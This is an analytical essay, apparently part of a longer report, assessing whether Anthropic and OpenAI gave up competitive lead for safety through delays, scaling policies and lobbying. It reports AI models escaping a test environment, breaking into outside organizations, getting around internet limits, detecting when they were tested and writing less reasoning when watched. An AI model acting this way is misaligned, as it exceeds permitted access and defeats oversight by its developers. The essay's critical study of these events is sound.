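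A more recent internal message is better evidence of how Amodei weighs money against his stated principles. In 2025, months after arguing publicly that democracies must set the terms for powerful AI, he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and acknowledged that people would accuse it of hypocrisy. He worried that the hope of future investment would give such investors "some soft power" over the company. He proposed to take as much as he could without agreeing to conditions, which he thought was still many billions of dollars, and to "hold firm" if they asked for more. He had the same fear in private as in public, and he decided the money was worth the risk.

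Former employees might have filled some gaps in Anthropic's record, but critics report that some of its severance agreements barred people from criticizing the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. The critics also say Anthropic addressed the practice only after an outsider exposed it in July 2024. Silence from people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing to say.

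The founders of OpenAI almost certainly feared what AI might do in the wrong hands, and Amodei probably believed his argument for leading in AI before he had a company that could profit from it. All of them also wanted money, influence or the best researchers, and several admitted this in writing. The same course of action nearly always addressed their fears and served their interests, so their private records cannot show which they would have put first if the two had conflicted.

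## Whether developers spent their lead on safety

A company that defends its lead on safety grounds should sometimes give up part of that lead for safety. A delay is better evidence than private records because a company that delays usually loses money or competitive position.

Judging a delay takes five pieces of information:

- how far ahead the developer was,
- how long the delay lasted,
- whether the developer chose it,
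- what it cost, and
- what the developer did with the time.

In February 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, reports that he was under pressure, as competitors were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered thorough tests anyway. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

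Anthropic chose this delay before anything had gone wrong, and used the time to answer the question that prompted it. But the delay lasted only about a week, so it can't have set the company back much, although Amodei called the decision painful.

Some apparent sacrifices were forced. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The Next Web reported that it did so because the White House had barred foreign nationals from using them, so the lost sales are not evidence of what Anthropic would give up voluntarily.

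### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote rules for when they should hold back for safety, and both have since made those rules depend on what their competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards they need. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, cites the clause as evidence that companies can't be left to slow themselves down. A company that waits gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers.

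The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for accidents. Someone planning a cyberattack will pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so once a rival has released an unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards on a similar one prevent little harm. But every system that might escape its developer's control adds a separate danger, so a rival's carelessness gives OpenAI no reason to accept that risk from its own model. If, for illustration, two companies each run a model with an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10%.

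In February 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer reported that the company had dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind, and had instead promised to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it was handling risks. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

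Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism, which quotes the interview, says the new policy flagrantly contradicts Anthropic's whole reason for existing.

That goes too far, because the new rule follows fairly directly from the argument for staying ahead. A company that thinks the world is safer with a careful developer in front has reason to pause when it can do so without losing its lead. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and in a race where the leaders are a few months apart, it could always decide that its lead is too small.

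Kaplan's reason is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices. If rivals copy Anthropic, a pause might have helped by leading them to pause too. Perhaps they copy only the practices that attract recruits, not those that delay development by months. In that case the Race to the Top can spread better testing and disclosure but can't slow anyone down.

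Anthropic had already let an earlier promise lapse. In 2023 it promised to define its AI Safety Level 4, a tier of dangerous abilities and matching protections, by the time its models reached Level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections without having defined Level 4 in the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its policy did give thresholds for Level 4, though these lacked the "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised.

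Anthropic revised the rule seven months before the release, so this was not a last-minute change to get one model out. But Anthropic did change the rule before it could constrain the company, and its website showed the change only in a marked-up document, not in the summary of revisions.

### Pauses that followed incidents

Both companies delayed work repeatedly in 2026.

| What the developer delayed | Length | What came before |
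|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of Mythos | February to June | Its judgment that the model was too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced in August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | A few weeks | The same attack, and a new model's skill at hacking |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments and some security tests | Several weeks, disclosed in August | Break-ins by its models at outside organizations |
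| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Open-ended, from September | New incidents involving its agents |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Concerns among its researchers |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | No incident, by its own account |
| Anthropic: use of each new model to build successors | 14 days | No incident, by its own account |

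OpenAI announced its August pause after one of its unreleased models escaped from a sealed test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company used the two weeks to harden its research environments and monitor more of what its models do, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that Greg Brockman later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

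OpenAI gave something up by pausing, but these pauses are weak evidence about its motives, because a company indifferent to safety would probably have paused too. After an AI system breaks into another business, its developer has to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators. If, for example, 95% of careful companies and 70% of careless ones would stop some training then, a pause multiplies the odds that the company is careful by less than 1.4.

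OpenAI put its largest run on hold partly because it found that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours calls the decision expensive and admirable. But the researchers who then tested Astra found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A delay for testing can't do much for safety if the developer releases the model even when the results are inconclusive.

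Anthropic first treated the problem as OpenAI's. In July it had disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for a pause. Less than two weeks after making that claim, Anthropic announced pauses of its own. This looks like the uneven scrutiny that motivated reasoning would produce.

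Anthropic's response was substantial once it came. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Setting these criteria in advance makes it harder for impatient managers to declare success early, although Anthropic still judged whether each team had met them.

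Employees may deserve part of the credit for the pauses. In late July more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune reported that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. If so, companies have a commercial reason to be cautious whatever their executives believe, because they need to keep researchers who are worried about the risks.

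Gizmodo argues, more cynically, that calls for a slowdown let the companies look like champions of safety without taking much initiative. But it considers the pauses themselves a good place to start.

In September Sam Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might pace its development, perhaps together with other labs, though some of them might refuse. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) relays this account from Bloomberg. By the end of the month OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access, and the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites.

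OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns among its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior. Holding back a model before it has harmed any customers is better evidence of caution than pausing after an attack. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision would be stronger evidence of caution if OpenAI had withheld a model that did exactly what paying customers asked.

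### Delays that Anthropic chose in advance

Anthropic's best evidence that it spent its lead on safety is its longest delay. In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation appears in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software engineer who is scornful of the company. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in the same month the delay began, yet it held back its strongest model when no competitor was doing the same.

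Even so, The Next Web reported that the company's June release topped every major benchmark and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader among publicly available models. If Mythos and its successors were that far ahead, Anthropic did roughly what advocates of staying ahead expect a careful leader to do, using up months of its lead and remaining in front. However, the size of the lead is Amodei's own estimate, which he gave months later, as the company was preparing to sell shares. Keeping the model from the public also had mixed results for safety, since according to the engineer an unauthorized group gained access on the day Anthropic announced it.

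A still older case is harder to assess. Amodei has said that in the summer of 2022 he decided not to release a powerful model because he feared the risks. A few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and took the attention and most of the early market. Holding the model back may have been Anthropic's most expensive decision, but nobody knew then how large the market would be, so Amodei may not have understood how much he was giving up. Futurism calls his story mythologizing.

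The delay that drew the most notice came in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus on October 26 that it had put off a new model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, for more than a month. It said it did this to protect its intellectual property and the model's weights (the internal parameters, which a thief could use to run it), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described what was almost certainly the same delay. He put it at six weeks or more, from November to January, and attributed it to alignment as well as security. He wrote that no incident had caused it and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

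Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what the company did with the time:

- It was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders, after dozens had already moved.
- It built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.
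- It worked on its training data and training environments to improve alignment.

Most of this is relevant to the stated fears. But preventing theft also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company unworried about catastrophe would want to do it too. The alignment work is better evidence of concern, but Anthropic has not published how it divided the time between alignment and preventing theft.

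Outsiders can't check the delay either. As the engineer points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough. He still believes the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could settle whether the delay was real by looking at the old schedule and publishing what they find.

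Those evaluators have their own difficulties. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from August to October, and the engineer says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the commitment to give evaluators the same access as employees was excellent but has "not entirely survived contact with reality". He says full access is expensive and annoying because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

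### How much of the lead six weeks is

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial". By his estimate, only a few months usually separate the top American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. These figures partly support him, but he added in a note to the essay that smaller-scale work would continue and would recover some, though far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. The last column below assumes that this work recovers a third of the lost time.

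| Lead | Share used by six weeks | Share used by four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, over an American rival | 46% | 31% |
| 6 months, over China | 23% | 15% |
| 12 months, over China | 12% | 8% |

Amodei had suggested in 2025 that America might give up a quarter of its lead. Six weeks is close to a quarter of six months, the lowest estimate of the lead, so on that estimate at least, his conduct roughly matched his proposal.

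However, the comparison with China makes Anthropic look better than it should. A delay at one company doesn't reduce the national lead if OpenAI or Google is just as advanced and continues. Anthropic mainly risked its position among American companies, and the percentage there is much higher.

But OpenAI, its closest rival, had also paused training and shelved a release in September, and Anthropic had decided on its own delay by late October. If OpenAI lost four weeks over the same period, Anthropic's six-week delay set it back only two weeks relative to OpenAI. This fits a company that wants to slow down but feels held back by competition, though a company might also have delayed simply because it would lose little ground that autumn.

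Six weeks also makes little difference to the overall speed of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. At that speed, a year that included six weeks without progress would still bring nearly 1.8 times the progress of a year at the old speed.

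### Fourteen days against sixty to ninety

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. He wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and to let a regulator lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported his view that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

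The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that after six more generations Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, in which case the waits would gain humanity 84 days. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. After reading Amodei's new essay, he thinks he should have written 85 instead of 50.

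Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström partly acknowledges, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research while it waits. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *d* days sets the company back by only *d* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model (invented) | Setback from 14 days | From 60 days | From 90 days |
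|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Three times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

If each new Claude is only a little better at research than the last, Anthropic loses a couple of days per generation under the rule. It loses much more time only if AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically, which is the situation Amodei designed the rule for. That makes the rule sensible, but it also means Anthropic could adopt it in 2026 while giving up almost nothing. Amodei calls it an experiment, so the company has not promised to keep it once it becomes burdensome.

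People outside Anthropic might also not know whether it had kept the rule. The engineer at Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research, and that the essay doesn't commit the company to publishing a record of which jobs used the new model.

Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei wants competitors to accept the longer wait too and won't adopt it alone, but Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. Someone who accepts the argument for staying ahead would reply that a careful company that waits 90 days alone lets a less careful one take the lead. If Anthropic were about three months ahead of its American rivals and the new model doubled its research speed, a 90-day wait would halve its lead, and a second generation would use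 up nearly all of it. Anthropic would lose much less with a 30-day wait, and Amodei doesn't explain why he chose 14 days.

OpenAI made no comparable concession. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The engineer found no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement in it.

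### What the delays cost

Amodei wrote that slower launches inside and outside the company had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The prospectus partly supports him. It includes warnings that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors, and the company's lawyers had no reason to make it look virtuous to prospective investors.

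Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. If all of that growth depended on new models, falling six weeks behind schedule would leave revenue about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been, or some $2.6 billion a quarter. This is a rough upper limit, and the real loss is probably far smaller because the company kept improving and selling other models.

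Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. By the end of November it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways of detecting misuse. The engineer concluded that the products it could sell that quarter had arrived on schedule.

Some observers think a slowdown would make the companies money. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS (*Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*) that most business customers don't use the most advanced models. Training new models costs billions of dollars, so selling the existing ones for longer would improve profits just as the companies prepare to list their shares. This reasoning applies better to an industry-wide slowdown than to Anthropic's, because a company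 that waits alone may lose customers to a rival's newer model.

#### The computing contracts

Anthropic has committed itself to enormous growth. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, quotes The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which the company can't cancel. Mowshowitz's own total for its computing commitments is roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $67 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

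Anthropic chose to sign these contracts, but a company that might need to stop training for a year should hesitate to do so, because it would have to pay for the chips whether or not it could safely train on them. It could use many of them to serve customers or do safety research, so a pause would not waste all the money. But the contracts make a long pause more expensive every year.

The same prospectus weakens lack of money as an excuse for Anthropic. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81 billion in its share offering, so Stratechery's description of AI companies with little slack no longer fits it. Its reported loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of the year was mostly an accounting effect of its own rising value. It could easily afford a six-week delay, and probably a much longer one. It is constrained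 by its fear of falling behind and the expectations of its new shareholders.

Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, beyond admitting evaluators. By his account, the company's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A month later, Amodei proposed a legal limit on the speed of that process. The plan and the proposal are consistent if the limit binds everyone, but the prospectus suggests that Anthropic would go ahead without one. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school made a similar complaint, saying that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could advance faster than safety.

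#### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay and closed at $106.45. If investors had expected the delay to cost the company a lot, the price should have fallen, so the rise seems to suggest that Anthropic gave up little by delaying, or even profited.

The share price is poor evidence for that. The company had disclosed the delay in its prospectus five weeks earlier, so the price already reflected at least part of it. The engineer points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy. The stock was also very volatile. It had fallen to $73.85 on November 25 and recovered to $91.88 before the essay appeared, a rise of 24% without any announcement about safety. The price shows at most that investors did not regard the essay as a disaster.

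Critics also point to timing. Fudan University (2026) noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June only days after it reportedly filed confidential papers for its share offering. The engineer lists other warnings close to a product launch or financing event, though he concedes that he can't prove anyone planned the timing. Such coincidences are easy to find when a company has frequent launches and financing events. If Anthropic had one such event a month, evenly spaced, about two-thirds of all days would fall within ten days of one.

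#### Amodei's claim of sacrifice

The delay of Mythos is the strongest support for Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up revenue and lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term. He adds that it doesn't always do so, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside.

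On the available record, Anthropic's four-month delay for Mythos was a real and probably large sacrifice of its lead, the six weeks for its next model were a smaller one, and the 14-day wait has sacrificed almost nothing so far. There is less evidence that OpenAI used its lead for safety. It stopped mostly after its agents had attacked someone, and its strongest example, GPT-6.1 Astra, involved a model that many customers might not have wanted. Neither company has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose its place at the front.

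Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time, or why he would then be willing to stop.

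## What developers asked governments to do

A developer that says its competitors prevent it from slowing down can still ask governments to slow all developers down. Its lobbying is therefore a better test of that excuse than its release schedule.

Requests to governments differ in how much they would burden the company making them. Some would widen the company's lead without burdening it, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to its foreign rivals. Some would bind the company along with its rivals, such as compulsory safety tests. Others would help its business without improving safety, even when the company presents them as necessary to beat China.

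Sincere and insincere companies both want to hold back foreign rivals, so asking governments to do this is almost no evidence of motive. But if, to use invented numbers, 50% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones would ask for a rule that binds their own company, such a request multiplies the odds of sincerity by 2.5. Sincere companies also want favours for their business, but they have less reason to stretch a safety argument to justify them. If 20% of sincere companies and 50% of insincere ones would do that, a stretched argument multiplies the odds by 0.4.

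The table applies this to the main requests from 2024 to 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in 2024. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

| Request | Who made it | Cost to the company | Evidence about motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip export controls | Anthropic, and OpenAI more loosely | Almost none | Very little |
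| Limits on distillation | Anthropic | None, and it protects sales | Very little |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI | None, and it saves money | Suggests rationalization |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI in 2025 | None, and it removes duties | Suggests rationalization |
| Protection from laws like SB 1047 | OpenAI in 2025; Anthropic's chief executive had mixed feelings about the bill | None, and it removes duties | Suggests rationalization at OpenAI |
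| SB 53 | Anthropic in 2025, and OpenAI later as a model for other states | Small | Weakly suggests tracking |
| Mandatory outside testing, with power to block a release | Anthropic in 2026 | Possibly large | Suggests tracking |
| Mandatory national safety rules | OpenAI in September 2026 | Depends on the details | Weakly suggests tracking |

### Two submissions in March 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6, and OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025) replied a week later. Both companies were trying to please the same officials, so flattery and talk of American dominance are poor evidence of what either believed, and the differences between their requests are more useful.

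| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Voluntary, in return for legal protection | Required if evidence shows critical national security risks |
| Government's AI Safety Institute | Perhaps "reimagine" it as a single point of contact for companies | Keep it and build on its testing agreements |
| State AI laws | Federal override | No request |
| Chips for China | Keep the controls, and perhaps add chips used for running models and for reinforcement learning | Add Nvidia's H20 chip, and fund enforcement |
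| Chips for other countries | Put more countries in the most trusted group and end its caps on computing power | Review smaller orders, and require agreements against smuggling |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work | No request |
| Security at AI companies | Share classified intelligence about threats | Share intelligence and write new security standards |
| Electricity | New transmission lines, faster permits, tax credits and loans | 50 more gigawatts by 2027, with faster permits |
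| Government use of AI | Faster approval and purchasing | AI help wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video |
| Duties on AI companies | Give computing power to public universities | Possible mandatory tests |

The companies' requests largely overlapped. Both wanted cheap electricity, government customers and controls on chip exports to China, which would have helped them whatever they believed about risk.

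OpenAI's request on state laws is harder to reconcile with its earlier warnings. Lehane complained about 781 state bills and argued that American companies would have to obey them while Chinese ones could more easily escape. OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership that would protect companies that joined from liability and from state rules on the safety of frontier models. It did not ask Congress to replace the state rules with binding federal ones, though a single national standard might well be better than fifty different ones. Lehane's example of a state rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, so OpenAI was presumably worried about later bills like it.

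The copyright request has an even weaker link to safety. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over." Meyer (2025) reported it that way the same day in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. One possible defence, that anything slowing a careful leader makes the world less safe, would justify almost any subsidy or exemption the leader wanted. It also leaves out the possibility that OpenAI could pay for licences, which would not necessarily end America's lead.

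OpenAI also spoke differently about speed than it had two years earlier, when it preferred a slow takeoff. Lehane told the government that the time needed to improve a model kept shrinking, and he presented this as a source of freedom and prosperity. If OpenAI's requests had followed its stated beliefs about takeoff, it should have asked for more safeguards as progress sped up.

The political climate explains the change better. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described leading AI companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting the policies they needed to grow and beat China. A new administration that disliked regulation had taken office, while nothing since 2023 had made advanced AI look safer.

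Anthropic wrote to the same administration and still raised the possibility of mandatory testing. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It also asked the government to build up its own ability to test models, so that officials could decide whether to require tests. This request is modest evidence that Anthropic was sincere, because a company that wanted to be left alone would prefer less informed regulators.

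In his ChinaTalk interview, Dario Amodei defended export controls as an alternative to accelerating, but in its submission Anthropic asked the government for both. It wanted tighter controls and enough new electricity to run ten training clusters of the size it expected each leading model to need by 2027. Anthropic explained why America should be ahead, but did not mention using any of the lead for safety work or say that the country might later have to slow down.

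When the government published its plan that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised it for speeding up construction but still asked for strict export controls and transparency standards.

### What changed by late 2026

OpenAI reversed its position on September 9, 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. OpenAI wanted common testing standards, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI also asked for mandatory evaluations before a model's release.

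OpenAI endorsed four California bills on the same day. It had previously lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that OpenAI admitted it had not always supported the bills and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

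This looks like a company changing its mind on new evidence, and against its own convenience. The endorsements were cheap, however. Newsom signed two of the bills that same Wednesday, so OpenAI's support can hardly have helped them pass. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) looked at what the four would do:

- SB 813 creates a way to approve independent evaluators, but does not itself make developers hire them.
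- AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, with rules on their independence.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.
- SB 1119 requires risk assessments and child-safety audits for companion chatbots.

The last request might burden OpenAI, but it concerns children, not catastrophe. None of the four would require OpenAI to delay a dangerous model.

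National rules could cost a developer much more than state rules if Congress passed them, but a company can safely support a strict law that it expects to fail. Suppose a federal law would cost a developer $100 million a year and has a 10% chance of passing, while a state law would cost $40 million a year and has a 60% chance. The expected annual cost is $10 million for the federal law and $24 million for the state law. If lobbying for the federal law persuades the state to wait, the developer lowers its expected costs by asking for the stricter law.

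*AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) raises this suspicion about OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) that wanted federal law to override state laws, while the company itself was now promising to support state laws until Congress acted. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* also favours state efforts to align around SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Brockman may disagree with his company, or OpenAI may be content to have money spent on both sides, but in either case he was funding the outcome that would cost OpenAI less.

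The call for national rules also came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Some regulation probably looked inevitable by then, and a company that expects to be regulated would rather help write the rules. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI believed about risk than the same request would have been in March 2025, when nobody in Washington was pressing for such rules.

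Anthropic's position changed less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating the most powerful models somewhat like aircraft. Outside experts would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. By the end of November, he also wanted a legal limit on how soon a company could use a new model to build the next one.

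He says he had not asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and he thought legislators would probably regulate the wrong things. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that hardly mattered could take 95% of the effort. So he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 and preferred transparency laws, which would at least produce evidence. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws then settled the question.

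This explanation is convenient because it excuses a developer from binding rules until its products are dangerous. But Anthropic had told the government in March 2025 that developers should have to test their models if evidence of critical risks appeared. It said this before it knew whether such evidence would appear, and it asked for the testing requirement once it thought the evidence had appeared. OpenAI set no such condition when it asked for voluntary cooperation.

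The rule's burden on Anthropic is uncertain. Anthropic already runs many of the tests it wants to make compulsory, so complying would be easier for it than for a rival starting from nothing. But the company with the most capable model is also the most likely to have a release blocked, and Anthropic was often that company when Amodei, its CEO, proposed the rule.

### From a larger lead to more safety

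Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is the company's fullest case for export controls. It describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the US government has stopped chip smuggling, closed Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers and acted against distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the second, the US government has done little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China uses them more widely in its economy and army, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

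Anthropic's strongest argument is about computing power. It cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If those figures are roughly right, controls could widen America's lead considerably.

It is less clear that a wider lead would make AI safer. Anthropic expects it to relieve the pressure on companies to release models without proper testing. But in the good scenario it describes, several American companies share the frontier, and they would still be racing one another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. American companies were already competing hard when the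 gap was wider, and when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, its closest competitors were American.

Anthropic also expects a large lead to make China readier to cooperate on safety, because the United States could make bigger offers and threats. But a country that is two years behind may see a safety agreement as an attempt to keep it behind, and may cut corners to catch up. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and the two countries first agreed to limit their strategic missiles in 1972, when they were roughly equal. AI may be different, but this history gives little reason to assume that a large lead would make agreement more likely.

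The largest gap is that nobody in the good scenario slows down. The American lead is still growing in 2028, but it should be shrinking or at least holding steady if companies were using months of it for safety work. Amodei suggested in 2025 that a quarter of the lead could be used this way. That would allow three to six months of extra safety work with a lead of 12 to 24 months, but Anthropic doesn't include any such plan. It asks the government for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and help with exporting American AI. None of these would oblige Anthropic to do anything, and limits on distillation would directly protect its sales.

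*2028* gave policymakers good reasons to help Anthropic stay ahead without giving them any reason to expect something from the company in return. Amodei partly addressed this in September, when he proposed that democracies use their lead to slow down.

#### Nvidia's opposite interest

American developers lose little from chip controls and may gain, since chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to other customers. Nvidia loses a large market and has argued against the controls. The best-known objection to them is that they push China to build its own chip industry.

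Nvidia also says it wants to protect the American lead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, telling senators in 2023 that they had to balance national security and the abuse of technology against "preserving the U.S. lead". Anthropic and Nvidia appeal to the same goal but want opposite policies, and each wants the policy that suits its business. Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's case because it would profit has to dismiss Nvidia's for the same reason, and would still not know whether controls work.

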